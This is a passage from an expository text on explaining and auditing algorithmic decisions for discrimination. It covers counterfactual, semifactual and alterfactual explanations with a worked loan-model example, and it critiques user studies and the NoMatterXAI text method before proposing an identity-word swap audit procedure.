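Q's refusal depends on her group and sex together but on neither alone, and Huang and Grote describe the same pattern in hiring. An applicant who was denied an interview may also have been denied one as a white woman or as a man of her own race, but would have got one as a white man. They hold that this last fact is enough to contest the decision, so ruling out discrimination means checking every combination.

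Each of k two-valued features can either change or stay as it is, which gives 2ᵏ combinations, and in one of them nothing changes. That leaves

2ᵏ − 1

checks for each person. Three features need 7 checks, and thirty need more than a billion. Features with more than two values, such as religion, push the number up faster.

A joint test, which changes every inadmissible feature at once, works in Q's case but can fail when effects cancel. For example, a different lender might give three points to majority women and minority men, and none to anyone else. P scores 58 there too. Changing her group or her sex alone would raise her score to 61 and get her the loan, but changing both would leave it at 58, so the joint test would not detect the lender's use of group and sex.

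An auditor who can run the model needs only computing time to do even the 1,023 checks required for ten features. The number is a much bigger obstacle for a company that must choose which counterfactuals to give each applicant, and for an applicant who can ask only a few questions.

### One person's explanation does not cover anyone else

As R's case showed, changing group and sex can leave one applicant's decision unchanged even though the same change would reverse another's. Explanations also reach only some applicants. American lenders must give reasons to the people they refuse, so those who benefit from a bias rarely hear about it. A majority man who earns $56,000 scores 62 and gets his loan, whereas a majority woman with the same income scores 59 and is refused. His approval depends on his sex, but he gets no explanation and has no reason to ask for one. Wachter and colleagues recommended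 explaining favorable decisions as well as unfavorable ones, which would at least record cases like his.

Huang and Grote stress that a counterfactual about one person's race does not establish discrimination against that person's racial group as a whole. It proves that the model relies on race, but not how many people this affects or whether it helps or harms them.

Explanations also go out of date. Barocas and colleagues point out that lenders routinely retrain their credit models, so the explanations an auditor collects over a year may come from several models. If a counterfactual from January changes the applicant's sex, it proves that January's model relied on sex, but the lender may have replaced that model by June.

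This is consistent with the finding of Yadav and colleagues that one closest counterfactual reveals every feature a linear model relies on. Their result assumes that every feature can change freely and that the model holder must return the closest point. A linear formula also gives each feature the same weight for every applicant, so an answer about Q holds for P and R. The lender in the example uses a linear formula too, but its explanations miss sex because it reports only changes that real people could make, and chooses which of those to report.

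### Letting people ask their own questions

To address these problems, Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own choosing on the model, with help from a case worker. P could ask what would have happened if she were a man, and that single query would give her grounds for a complaint.

Their main example is Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder. His rejections from low-skilled service jobs led to a discrimination lawsuit over the employers' use of personality tests. His case depends most on the counterfactual that he would have got an interview if he had not scored badly on the test. If that were false, he could hardly blame the test for his rejection. He would also have to show that his illness caused the low score and had little bearing on how well he could do the work.

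Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support the last point. Another applicant with the same counterfactual might have no such reports and therefore no case. Huang and Grote conclude that no standard procedure can pick the right counterfactual for everyone, because its value depends on facts that only the applicant knows. A query about the test can establish that the model relies on the score, but linking the score to Behm's illness takes other evidence.

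The first drawback is the risk to confidentiality. With enough answers, someone can reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it. Huang and Grote note that privacy protections work only if the number of queries is limited. Barocas and colleagues raised the same problem earlier about tools that let applicants explore the effects of different changes. They expected companies worried about trade secrets and gaming to restrict these tools.

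The loan model illustrates how tight the limit would have to be. Suppose an applicant sees only decisions and knows that the income threshold for each combination of group and sex is a multiple of $1,000, up to $100,000. By halving the range each time, she can find one threshold in seven queries and all four in 28. P, Q and R could find all four by pooling ten queries each. If the lender also returned scores, and they knew that the formula was a weighted sum, they could work out the whole formula from four well-chosen queries. Returning only decisions therefore protects the lender better and still gives P what she needs.

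Ten queries would be enough to test all seven combinations of three inadmissible features, but not all 15 combinations of four. Huang and Grote suggest either testing the most plausible suspicions first or spreading the queries over different kinds of features. With a lender like this one, the applicant would do better to start by changing all the inadmissible features to the favored values. If the refusal stands, as it would for R, no smaller set of those changes could have reversed it. If it turns into an approval, as it would for Q, she can change the features back one at a time to see which were needed. This shortcut assumes that no change toward the favored values lowers the score, which an applicant usually cannot verify.

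The other large difficulty is that applicants need expertise to know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare the applicant to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows everything about her own life but not which part of it is relevant. Behm knew that he had bipolar disorder, but he might not have realized that it could affect a personality test. A case worker who knew the law, the model and previous complaints could suggest the right query. Huang and Grote would also expand model cards, which are short public documents describing a model, to list the features it uses most. Such knowledge can also help people game the system, and Huang and Grote concede that those who are already privileged are best placed to do so.

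They leave open how much of this burden is worth bearing. They argue that the alternatives, such as having independent institutions certify models, give the individual no role. That is a good reason to let P ask her question, but her question cannot replace an audit. People with the time and confidence to complain are not a random sample of those the model affects, and the men who gain from the formula have no reason to query it. R could use all her queries on group and sex and get the same refusal each time. She would have no grounds to contest the lender's decision, but she would know that neither feature had affected it. Counterfactual explanations do not provide this information. For this reason, Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2026), in *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse*, treat alterfactual explanations, which identify features that are irrelevant to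 a decision, as a complement.

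## Alterfactual explanations: changing a feature to show that the decision stays the same

R wants to know whether her sex affected her refusal, which she cannot learn from the size of the raise she needs. An *alterfactual explanation* addresses her question directly by showing a version of her application in which some features have changed as much as possible but the decision is the same. Mertes, Karle and colleagues (2022) introduced the idea in *Alterfactual Explanations*. They wanted an explanation that would support telling a credit applicant, "No matter what your skin color is, the decision would not change." For some simple models, one altered application can support that claim, but usually it supports a much narrower one.

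### Four explanations of one refusal

In *Relevant Irrelevance*, Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024) compare four kinds of explanation for one refused credit applicant. The table adapts their comparison to R, who earns $40,000 and needs a score of 60. It assumes the lender also records shoe size but gives it no weight.

| Explanation | What the lender could tell R | Score of the case described |
|---|---|---|
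| Factual | We also refused another minority woman, who earns $41,000. | 41 |
| Semifactual | Even if you earned $59,000, we would have refused you. | 59 |
| Counterfactual | If you earned $60,000, we would have approved you. | 60 |
| Alterfactual | No matter what your shoe size is, we would have refused you. | 40 |

The semifactual and the counterfactual both change her income, which affects the model's decision, but only the counterfactual changes it enough to cross the decision boundary. The alterfactual changes a feature that has no effect on the decision.

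*Semifactual*, or "even if", explanations are much older than alterfactual ones. *"Even if" Explanations* (Aryal and Keane, 2023) traces the use of semifactuals in AI to 2004, when researchers proposed justifying a decision by citing a more extreme case with the same outcome. For example, if a hospital discharges a patient with a moderate temperature, an earlier patient who went home with a much higher temperature is a more convincing precedent than one with the same temperature.

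These explanations can mislead when they involve an inadmissible feature. The lender could truthfully tell R that it would have refused her even if she were a man, since she would then score 43. Aryal and Keane describe an experiment by the psychologists McCloy and Byrne in which people read about Philip, who has an allergic reaction to an ice-cream sundae. When they read that he would have reacted even if he had chosen the banana split, they judged his choice of dessert to be less of a cause. An "if only" statement had the opposite effect. R might likewise conclude, wrongly, that this lender ignores sex. Aryal and Keane argue that a fair semifactual should not change a proxy, and that the unchanged outcome should not depend on subtle interactions with other features.

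Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *"Even if ..."*, warn that a semifactual can be put to "evil" use by persuading people that nothing could change the decision and that they must accept it. A semifactual can also help people by showing them where effort would be wasted. Kenny and Huang (2023), in *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes*, prefer to use semifactuals to explain favorable outcomes. A patient might learn that half the dose of a drug would still keep the risk of a disease low.

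Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) point out in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* that semifactuals have no universally accepted formal definition. Some methods look for a change to a few features that does not move the case further from the decision boundary. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2024), in *Even-if Explanations*, instead define a semifactual as the largest change that keeps the decision, regardless of how far the altered case is from the boundary. Under this definition, the only difference is that an alterfactual must also stay the same distance from the boundary as the original case.

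### What the definition requires

Let M be the model, x the original case, B the decision boundary and d a measure of distance. Mertes and colleagues define an alterfactual explanation as an altered case a that

maximizes d(x, a), subject to M(a) = M(x) and d(a, B) = d(x, B)

The first condition, that the decision stays the same, is necessary because a case on the other side of the boundary can be equally far from it. For example, an applicant who scores 80 clears the threshold by as much as R misses it.

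The second condition excludes features that affect the score without reversing this particular decision. If R were a man, R would still be refused, but would be 17 points short of the threshold instead of 20, so the male version of R is not an alterfactual. Because the condition depends on the score, an outsider who sees only decisions cannot easily check whether an alleged alterfactual is genuine.

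The change has to be as large as possible because a small one is weak evidence that the feature is irrelevant. An example that changed shoe size by half a size would convince few people that shoe size is irrelevant.

In a linear model such as the lender's, an alterfactual that changes only one numerical or two-valued feature proves that the model does not rely on that feature for any applicant. If the decision and the distance from the boundary stay the same, so does the score, and changing one feature leaves a weighted sum the same only if that feature's weight is zero. Because the model uses the same weights for every applicant, the result holds for all of them. Ruling out reliance on religion takes more alterfactuals, because the model can give each religion its own weight and one alterfactual proves only that two of those weights are equal.

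The definition also allows several features to change at once, which creates a loophole. P earns $58,000 and scores 58, the same as a majority man who earns $52,000. He meets both conditions even though his income, group and sex all differ from P's and all affect the score. The lender could present him to P as evidence that group and sex make no difference, but with her income he would score 64 and get the loan.

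Mertes and colleagues illustrate alterfactuals with a diagram in which the alterfactual moves parallel to the decision boundary. With two features, this movement isolates an irrelevant feature only if the boundary is parallel to that feature's axis. If the boundary is slanted, moving along it changes both features, and their effects cancel out. An auditor should therefore accept only alterfactuals that change the feature being tested and no others, including other inadmissible ones.

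### Do alterfactuals help people understand a model?

Mertes and colleagues recruited 113 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to work out how an AI detected forged historical documents. The AI was imaginary and followed rules that the participants could not see:

- A document of up to 50 words is a forgery.
- A document of 51 to 150 words is a forgery if its parchment is light or medium, and authentic if it is dark.
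- A longer document is authentic.

Word count therefore always mattered, parchment color mattered only for documents of 51 to 150 words, and the year of creation never mattered.

Participants saw alterfactuals, counterfactuals, both or neither. They studied examples, then predicted the AI's decision on eight documents. They were paid $5, plus 50 cents for each correct answer. Finally, they rated how relevant each feature was to the AI's decisions. Mertes and colleagues used these ratings to measure understanding.

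The alterfactual group understood the features better than every other group. The table shows by how much, using Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations.

| Alterfactual group compared with | All features | Parchment color alone |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 0.89 | 1.80 |
| Both kinds | 1.24 | 1.72 |
| No explanation | 0.82 | 1.21 |

The gain came from better understanding of parchment color, the feature that mattered only sometimes. The groups did not differ significantly in their understanding of word count or of the year of creation (p = .305 for the year). The year is the most relevant of the three features to an auditor, who usually hopes to learn that an inadmissible feature never matters. The study found no clear benefit for the year, but too few people looked at the explanations to rule one out.

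Participants had to press a button to see an explanation, and Mertes and colleagues moved anyone who never pressed it into the no-explanation group. The reported statistics imply final groups of about 15 people for alterfactuals, 19 for counterfactuals, 11 for both and 68 for neither. If the groups started out equal in size, around 40 people never looked at the explanations. Comparing the other groups with the no-explanation group therefore partly compares people who chose to look with people who did not.

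Mertes and colleagues had expected showing both kinds of explanation to work best, and the poor result surprised them. They suggest that the combination overwhelmed people, but with only about 11 people in that group, the result could easily be a fluke.

The groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they predicted the AI's verdicts. The paper reports F(3,110) = 2.63 and p = .217, but that F value corresponds to a p of about .05, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong. Satisfaction with the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly either (p = .219).

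The paper's sample explanation breaks the definition's second condition. The original document has 40 words on dark parchment and dates from 150 BC. The alterfactual has light parchment and dates from AD 200. The AI calls both forgeries, but it would call the dark one authentic at 51 words and the light one only at 151, so changing the parchment moved the document much further from an authentic verdict. A participant who saw only this example could reasonably have concluded that parchment color was irrelevant.

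### Generating alterfactuals for images

The researchers in the forgery study could write the alterfactuals by hand because they had made up the rules. Mertes, Huber and colleagues built a system that generates alterfactuals for a real neural network. They trained a small network to tell ankle boots from sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, a set of grayscale pictures of clothes, and it reached 96.7 percent accuracy.

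The system is a *generative adversarial network*, which consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator receives a picture and some random noise, and produces an altered picture. The discriminator receives real and generated pictures, each with a class label, and learns to tell them apart. To fool it, the generator has to make pictures that look real and fit their class. The generator's training minimizes the sum of four terms:

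L = L_adversarial + L_classifier + L_similarity + L_distance

1. L_adversarial comes from the contest with the discriminator and rewards realistic pictures.
2. L_classifier is a penalty that grows as the shoe classifier's output for the altered picture departs from its output for the original.
3. L_similarity is the structural similarity index, a measure that tracks how alike two pictures look to people. Minimizing it pushes the altered picture away from the original.
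4. L_distance is a penalty for moving closer to the decision boundary or further from it.

The fourth term needs an approximation, because nobody can directly calculate how far a picture is from a neural network's boundary. Mertes and colleagues trained a *support vector machine*, a simpler model with a flat boundary, to predict the classifier's decisions from the activity in the classifier's second-to-last layer. The penalty is the change in distance from the simpler model's boundary. They concede that an unchanged distance does not guarantee that only irrelevant features have changed, but they found it a good indicator in their experiments.

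The same system produces counterfactuals if it is set to target the opposite class and reward similarity, without the fourth term. For the shoe pictures, 87.7 percent of its counterfactuals changed class, and 96.2 percent of its alterfactuals kept their class. The alterfactuals changed the color of a shoe or the width of a boot's shaft, while the counterfactuals added or removed the shaft.

The appendix to *Relevant Irrelevance* reports three more experiments, which left out the distance term so that the method would not need access to the classifier's inner layers. A similarity of 1 means two pictures are identical.

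| Pictures | Distance term | Alterfactuals that kept their class | Average similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ankle boots and sneakers | Yes | 96.20% | 0.32 |
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | No | 95.92% | 0.425 |
| Faces with masks worn correctly or incorrectly | No | 84.27% | 0.091 |
| The same faces in grayscale | No | 48.89% | 0.002 |

In the grayscale examples in the appendix, only the mask stays the same. More than half of the generated pictures changed class, so the generator was clearly altering something that affected the classifier's decisions. The unchanged mask therefore does not support the interpretation, given in a caption, that everything else is irrelevant.

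Mertes and colleagues ran a second user study with 131 people aged 18 to 29 at the University of Augsburg. The four groups, of 32 or 33 people each, saw the same combinations of explanations as the groups in the forgery study. Participants predicted the classifier's decision on eight shoes, including some that it misclassified. They then rated the relevance of four features: whether the shoe had a shaft, whether it had a raised heel, how wide the shaft was, and the shoe's color and pattern.

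The results were almost the reverse of those in the first study. People who saw alterfactuals now predicted the decisions better than people with no explanation (d = 0.79), and so did people who saw both kinds (d = 0.97). Alterfactuals also beat counterfactuals (d = 0.51, p = .042), although that difference would not be significant after a standard correction for six comparisons. Showing both kinds did not worsen predictions this time, which weakens the idea that the combination overwhelms people. But the groups did not differ significantly in how well they understood the features, either overall (p = .455) or when the researchers analyzed relevant and irrelevant features separately (p = .379).

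Mertes and colleagues suggest that people already knew what distinguishes a boot from a sneaker, and the group without explanations did identify the relevant features very well. It is also uncertain which features the network used. The researchers classed two as relevant and two as irrelevant, based on their own experience and two standard feature-importance tools. Neither study asked anyone to find a bias, so it is still unknown whether alterfactuals help people detect one.

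### From one unchanged decision to "no matter what"

An altered application that gets the same decision shows that one set of new values leaves one person's decision unchanged, which is not enough to show that the decision would stay the same "no matter what" value the feature took.

Unchanged decisions are easy to find even in a biased model. In the loan model with evenly spread incomes, the lender could truthfully tell 97 percent of applicants that they would have received the same decision if their sex were different. Collecting thousands of such examples would not show that the model is unbiased, because the search selects only unchanged decisions. The distance condition would expose the bias in each case, but only to someone who can see the scores.

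Even that condition does not cover the values in between. Suppose a lender deducts five points from applicants aged 30 to 40. If an auditor changes a 22-year-old's age to 75, her score stays exactly the same, so this is a valid alterfactual, but at 35 she would lose five points. Searching for the largest possible change favors extreme ages over the ones this lender penalizes.

Combinations of features cause a similar problem. Alfano and colleagues describe a hiring model that rejects people only if they want part-time work and ask for at least $5,000 a month. The company would hire an applicant who wants a full-time, on-site job for less than that. It would still hire them if they asked for either part-time work or at least $5,000, but not both. The largest change that keeps the decision the same combines remote work with one of the other two changes. Only the place of work is irrelevant,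 but someone who reads "even if you had asked for remote, part-time work" cannot tell that part-time work matters.

A region of cases is more informative than a single case. In *Interpretable Regional Descriptors*, Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues (2023) search for the largest box of feature values around an applicant within which the prediction stays the same. Unlike the anchors described earlier, the box can limit a feature to part of its range. In their example, a bank refuses a 22-year-old woman a €4,000 car loan because a model rates her a moderate risk. Her age alone can vary from 19 to 75 without changing that rating, but the range shrinks to 19 to 22 if the other features can also vary within the box.

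Dandl and colleagues prove that a box that is as large as it can be will cover the full range of any feature the model does not use. If such a box restricts a feature, the model must therefore use that feature. But a box can also cover the full range of a feature that the model does use. The box in their example includes both sexes, and they note that this does not make the model fair. Sex makes no difference to the rating of people inside the box, who are all 22 or younger and live in rented homes, but it could still affect the ratings of people outside it. The methods estimate each box from a limited number of sampled cases, so they can miss exceptions between the samples. Ruling out every exception requires a logical proof, which is possible for some models.

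An invisible change to an image can cancel the effect of a visible one on a classifier. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) change a photograph of a goose in small steps toward one of a Scottish terrier. At each step they remove the part of the change that would affect the classifier's confidence, and make a tiny adjustment to restore any confidence lost. The final picture looks like a dog, but the classifier still labels it a goose with very high confidence. They get similar results for every pairing of five pictures from different classes.

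In that picture, slight differences that people can hardly see keep the label the same, much as a $6,000 pay cut kept the score the same when P became a majority man. As an alterfactual, the picture would wrongly suggest that the classifier ignores everything that distinguishes a goose from a dog. The discriminator in the shoe system should catch an image as blatant as a dog labeled a goose, but it could miss a subtler offsetting change.

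### Work since 2024

*NoMatterXAI* (2024) extends alterfactuals to text and loosens the definition to require only that the distance to the boundary stay approximately the same. Some tolerance is hard to avoid in practice, and the shoe system also penalizes changes in distance without forbidding them. But whoever sets the tolerance decides how much a model can rely on a feature before that feature counts as relevant. With a tolerance of three points, changing R's sex in the loan model would count as an alterfactual.

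Finding the largest change that keeps a decision can also take too much computation. Alfano and colleagues proved that, with yes-or-no features, the problem can be solved efficiently for linear models and decision trees but is NP-complete for neural networks. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem efficiently. Artelt and colleagues added that some explanations are hard even to approximate. An alterfactual for a neural network's decision may therefore not show the largest possible change.

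Newer research on semifactuals examines why a decision stays the same after a large change to a feature. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026) gives the example of Mark, who has a credit score of 550 and gets a $20,000 loan. The bank would also have lent him $65,000, but not $70,000, so the loan amount matters to this bank even though it could more than triple without changing the decision. As the amount rises, it supports approval less, and his credit score, still 550, supports it more. Aryal and Keane found this pattern in 89 percent of about 10,000 of the best semifactuals from eight methods.

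Their own method includes the second feature in the explanation, so Mark learns that he could borrow $65,000 because his credit score is fair. In a study of 15 people, participants chose the fuller explanation over the plain one 69 percent of the time for approved loans and 80 percent of the time for refused ones. The fuller explanation could also help an auditor decide what to vary next. If an applicant is still refused when her sex is changed, and the explanation is that her income is very low, the auditor can make the same change for someone whose income is close to the threshold.

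## Generating alterfactual examples for text classifiers

A loan application has a field for the applicant's sex that an auditor can change, but an online comment has no such field. A comment about a woman might reveal her gender through a noun, two pronouns and a first name, and a *text classifier* (a model that sorts texts into categories such as toxic and non-toxic) could respond to any of them. In *NoMatterXAI*, Nguyen, Michels and colleagues generate alterfactual examples by replacing words with their opposites. An auditor can use part of the method, but the general version mostly finds irrelevant words that nobody was worried about.

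### Why text is harder than a table

An alterfactual must change a feature as much as possible. A patient's age, for example, might change from 0 to 100. Words have no such scale, and replacing "Monday" with the word furthest from it in meaning would probably make the sentence meaningless. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of "today is Monday" becoming "today is school". A useful replacement has to be far from the original in meaning but of the same kind, such as "ugly" for "pretty" or "Democrats" for "Republicans".

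Language software often represents a word as a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and related words tend to have embeddings that are close together. The distance between a word and a suitable replacement varies, so a program can't rely on one fixed distance to find replacements. In one widely used set of embeddings, "pretty" is 3.9 from "ugly", "republicans" is 1.3 from "democrats" and "Monday" is 0.4 from "Tuesday". Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the embeddings, but noise strong enough to produce a new word reliably also pulled the sentence away from its context. They therefore look up opposites instead.

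### How the algorithm works

The algorithm takes one text and a trained classifier, and goes through four steps:

1. **Rank the words.** It removes each word in turn and records how far the classifier's confidence in its original decision falls. The word whose removal matters least goes first.
2. **Find an opposite.** One version uses ConceptNet, a public database of relations between words. The other asks ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) for one antonym per word that fits the context.
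3. **Test the altered text.** The algorithm keeps the replacement only if the classifier chooses the same category, its confidence stays within 5 percentage points of the original, and the new text is similar enough to the old one. A program called the Universal Sentence Encoder rates the similarity, which must be at least 0.8.
4. **Continue** with the next word, up to a set maximum.

The algorithm searches ConceptNet first for an antonym, then for a word listed as distinct, and finally for another member of the same category. In the sentence "The children listened to jazz all day", it replaces "children" with "adults", "day" with "month" and "jazz" with "rock". It also rejects replacements that create a double negative, since these can restore the original meaning.

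Suppose a classifier is 90 percent confident that "My sister wrote this stupid article yesterday" is toxic. The algorithm skips common words such as "my" and "this". The similarity stays above 0.8 throughout. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Word | Confidence without the word | Replacement | Confidence with the replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yesterday | 90% | today | 90% | Kept |
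| article | 89% | book | 89% | Kept |
| wrote | 88% | read | 88% | Kept |
| sister | 84% | brother | 81% | Rejected |
| stupid | 20% | clever | 15% | Rejected |

The fourth column includes the replacements kept so far. "Brother" leaves the comment toxic but changes the confidence by 9 points, and "clever" changes the decision. The final alterfactual is "My sister read this stupid book today", which is still classified as toxic. It shows that three words made little difference. The test of "brother" also showed that the classifier's confidence depends on the sister's gender, but the alterfactual leaves that out.

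### How often it succeeds

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on four datasets and three classifiers. The classifiers were the language models DistilBERT, BERT and RoBERTa, trained for each task. They counted a success whenever the method found an alterfactual for a text. The table shows the range of results across the three classifiers when the method could replace several words.

| Dataset | Average words per text | ConceptNet | ChatGPT | Word deletion |
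|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | 9 | 78–79% | 68–71% | 96–97% |
| Hate speech | 14 | 92% | 79–85% | 99% |
| Emotion | 19 | 95–96% | 87–90% | 99–100% |
| Toxic comments | 43 | 90% | 80–83% | 97–98% |

The last column is a baseline that deletes unimportant words instead of replacing them. It comes from *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), which found that deletion could often reduce a sentence to a single word before the model changed its prediction. Deletion succeeded more often than replacement here, but it removed an average of 26 to 28 words from the 43-word toxic comments. The remaining text was often ungrammatical, so its high success rate does not make the examples useful as explanations.

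The method also succeeds easily, because replacing one word counts as a success. Letting it replace several words therefore barely changed its success rate. Even when allowed several replacements, the ConceptNet version replaced only about four or five words in an average toxic comment, and fewer than two in the shortest texts.

Failures are hard to interpret too. Between 43 and 70 percent of ConceptNet searches found no opposite, depending on the dataset. Generation can therefore fail for a text because ConceptNet lacks an opposite for a word, even if the classifier ignores that word.

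### Irrelevant by design

The general version starts with the words that matter least to the classifier, keeps the replacements that make little difference to its output and discards the rest. As in the loan model, a search that selects for unchanged decisions will find plenty of them even if the model is biased. So a 90 percent success rate is not evidence that the classifier ignores gender, religion or any other inadmissible feature.

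The 5-point tolerance can also hide effects that offset each other, as with the majority man who has P's score. The algorithm compares the whole altered text with the original, so if an earlier replacement lowered the confidence by 4 points, a change of gender could raise it by 8 and the text would still pass.

Some replacements change the text's meaning. One published example starts from a comment about a woman whom officials refused entry to the United States. The altered version says they approved her entry, calls the entry "perfectly illegal" where the original called the refusal legal, and describes a politician's remark as mature instead of silly. It also changes "her purported engagement" to "his", although the person is still "the woman". The example therefore doesn't show how the classifier would treat the same comment about a man.

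An unchanged decision can be a mistake. If a classifier gives a comment the same toxicity rating whether it calls someone silly or mature, it may be ignoring a word it should use. The toxicity classifiers chose the correct one of two categories only 65 to 73 percent of the time, so they probably ignored many such words.

The similarity requirement does little to prevent changes in meaning. Mahajan, Bansal and Karmaker (2023), in *The Daunting Dilemma with Sentence Encoders*, tested the Universal Sentence Encoder and four other sentence encoders. All five failed a test that required a paraphrase to score clearly closer to the original than a sentence with one word replaced by its opposite. For Wikipedia sentences that shared most of their words, the Universal Sentence Encoder's average similarity was 0.95 for pairs with the same meaning and 0.94 for pairs with different meanings. Questions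 with three words replaced by synonyms averaged only 0.74 similarity to the originals. A minimum of 0.8 can therefore reject synonym replacements while accepting changes in meaning.

In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) check for changes in meaning with a model that detects whether one sentence contradicts another. They wanted sentences with altered meanings, so they kept only clear contradictions. Two human annotators confirmed a change of meaning in at least 98 percent of the sampled pairs. An auditor could use the same kind of model to flag an unintended change, such as "refused" to "approved". The model might also flag a change the auditor wants to keep, such as "sister" to "brother", so a person should review the flagged pairs.

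### Replacing only gender words

A second version of the method changes only words that indicate gender, so it does test an inadmissible feature. It should usually succeed if the classifier ignores gender and usually fail if the classifier relies heavily on gender.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the success rate with a separate measure of gender bias across several classifiers. The correlation was −0.743, so the method tended to succeed less often on more biased classifiers. Three of the classifiers appear in the later user study as A, D and E, which suggests there were about five. With five classifiers, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about 15 percent of the time.

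The general version did almost as well, with a correlation of −0.714, although it did not target gender words. Perhaps the more biased classifiers were also more sensitive to changes in other words. The comparison therefore gives little evidence that the success rate tracked bias because the method targeted gender words.

### The user study

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether people could use alterfactuals to tell which of two classifiers was less biased. They recruited 149 people through Mechanical Turk and excluded those who answered too quickly or failed a check question, leaving 120. Each participant compared two of three classifiers, whose measured gender biases were 17.1 percent (A), 5.5 percent (D) and 0.7 percent (E).

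Participants did better than chance on all three comparisons. The paper reports test statistics instead of the number of correct answers. The figures below follow from those statistics if the listed degrees of freedom, which add up to 120, are actually group sizes.

| Classifiers compared | Difference in measured bias | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| A and E | 16.4 points | 29 of 45 (64%) |
| A and D | 11.6 points | 26 of 36 (72%) |
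| D and E | 4.8 points | 35 of 39 (90%) |

People made the most mistakes when choosing between the two classifiers that differ most, which should have been the easiest choice. The gap between 64 and 90 percent is too large to dismiss as chance, so something other than the difference in bias probably influenced the answers.

The explanations may have been part of the problem. For each classifier, participants read a sentence summarizing what happened when the researchers changed the gender words in 500 comments, but they did not see any of the altered comments. The example in the paper ends with the statement that the decisions "remained the same for 1.8% of the time". The survey form in the extended version of *NoMatterXAI* has the same wording, with "remained the same" in capitals, so the wording is not just a slip in the paper's description.

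Read literally, the sentence means that changing gender altered 98.2 percent of decisions. That is hard to reconcile with the bias measurements, since even the most biased classifier had a measured bias of 17.1 percent. The 1.8 percent could be the share of decisions that changed, or the share of all 500 comments for which the method found an alterfactual. The second share would be low if few comments mentioned gender.

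The sentence is inaccurate under either possibility, but the answers fit the second one better. If the percentage had measured changed decisions, participants who took the wording literally would have chosen the more biased classifier, but most chose the less biased one.

The study therefore tested whether people could compare two confusing percentages. The check question had already reminded participants that a system is unbiased if it treats "this man is ugly!" and "this woman is ugly!" alike, so they only had to pick the higher number. Nguyen and colleagues did not compare their explanation with a plain statement of how many decisions changed, which would have been simpler and probably clearer.

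### A corrected procedure

An auditor can keep the idea of replacing identity words and drop the search for successes:

1. Before running the classifier, write down the identity words to test and the replacement for each.
2. Select texts that contain at least one of these words.
3. Replace every word in the text that refers to the person's group, and change nothing else.
4. Read the pairs and exclude any that make no sense, before seeing how the classifier treats them.
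5. Run the classifier on both versions and record its decision and confidence for each.
6. Report all the pairs, including those for which the decision changed.

The auditor's choice of words to swap matters because the developer may have trained the classifier to ignore certain words. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) studied a toxicity classifier that assigned a 98 percent probability of toxicity to "Some people are gay" and 2 percent to "Some people are straight". They trained another version that replaced 35 identity words with a single placeholder. Swapping those words had no effect on its score, but swapping identity words outside the list still changed the score by an average of 0.090, compared with 0.091 for the original classifier. An auditor who tested only the 35 listed words would have wrongly concluded that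 identity words no longer affected the score.

Choosing replacements in advance also stops anyone from picking convenient ones later. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) tried both approaches with a language model, which either chose its own replacement for each group term or had to use a list the researchers had compiled. The list suits an audit better because others can check it and repeat the test.

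Replacing every identity word in a text avoids mismatches such as a woman and "his" engagement. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) reports that changing all the sensitive words also works better than changing one for training a fairer classifier. Simple search-and-replace can still produce grammatical errors, because "her" should sometimes become "him" and sometimes "his". *BTC-SAM* (2025) instead uses a language model to replace every reference to one group with a reference to another. In one of its sentences, about a leader admired by "his followers", only the pronoun indicates gender. A language model can handle the grammar, but the auditor should check that it has not changed anything else.

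A classifier is sometimes right to change its decision when the group named in a text changes. Garg and colleagues point out that "That's so gay" is arguably more toxic than "That's so straight", because people use the first as an insult. A classifier that decides differently on the two sentences relies on the word, but it may be right to do so. Garg and colleagues expected such cases to be rarer among comments that people had rated non-toxic, so they analyzed those comments separately. An auditor can do the same, or write simple test sentences in which the group should make no difference.

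The report should also give the denominator of each percentage. Suppose an auditor starts with 500 comments, of which 400 do not mention gender and 10 produce no sensible pair. The classifier changes its decision on 9 of the remaining 90. The auditor should report that changing gender altered 10 percent of the decisions tested. Dividing the 9 changes by all 500 comments gives 1.8 percent, which makes the classifier look much less sensitive to gender. Publishing only the other 81 pairs, as a collection of "no matter what" examples, would hide the changes.

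Results for each group can reveal problems that are not visible in the overall results. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four language models as hate-speech classifiers on 421 sentence templates, filling each with the names of seven groups. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and non-hateful sentences) above 95 percent. Yet switching only the group changed the verdict for 0.9 to 10.5 percent of the 325 hateful templates, depending on the model.

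To find which groups were affected, Wang and Song compared how often a model missed hateful statements about one group with how often it missed the same statements about the other six. Hy4 Preview, the model with the most changed verdicts, missed statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups. For example, it classified "I really can't stand trans people like you" as hateful, but not the same sentence about women.

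## Changing the feature and scoring the case again

A model that scores applicants from a table of features is easier to test than a text classifier, because an auditor can change one field and leave every other field exactly as it was. If the model is also *deterministic*, meaning that it always gives the same input the same score, one new score is enough to show what a change does to a case. Models whose answers vary between runs need further controls. For a deterministic model, the procedure has four steps:

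1. List the inadmissible features and the values each can take.
2. Choose the cases to test.
3. Score each case again with every combination of those values, keeping all other inputs the same.
4. For each combination, record how far the score moved and whether the decision changed, or *flipped*.

The original case and one altered version form a pair, and the *flip rate* is the share of pairs in which the two decisions differ.

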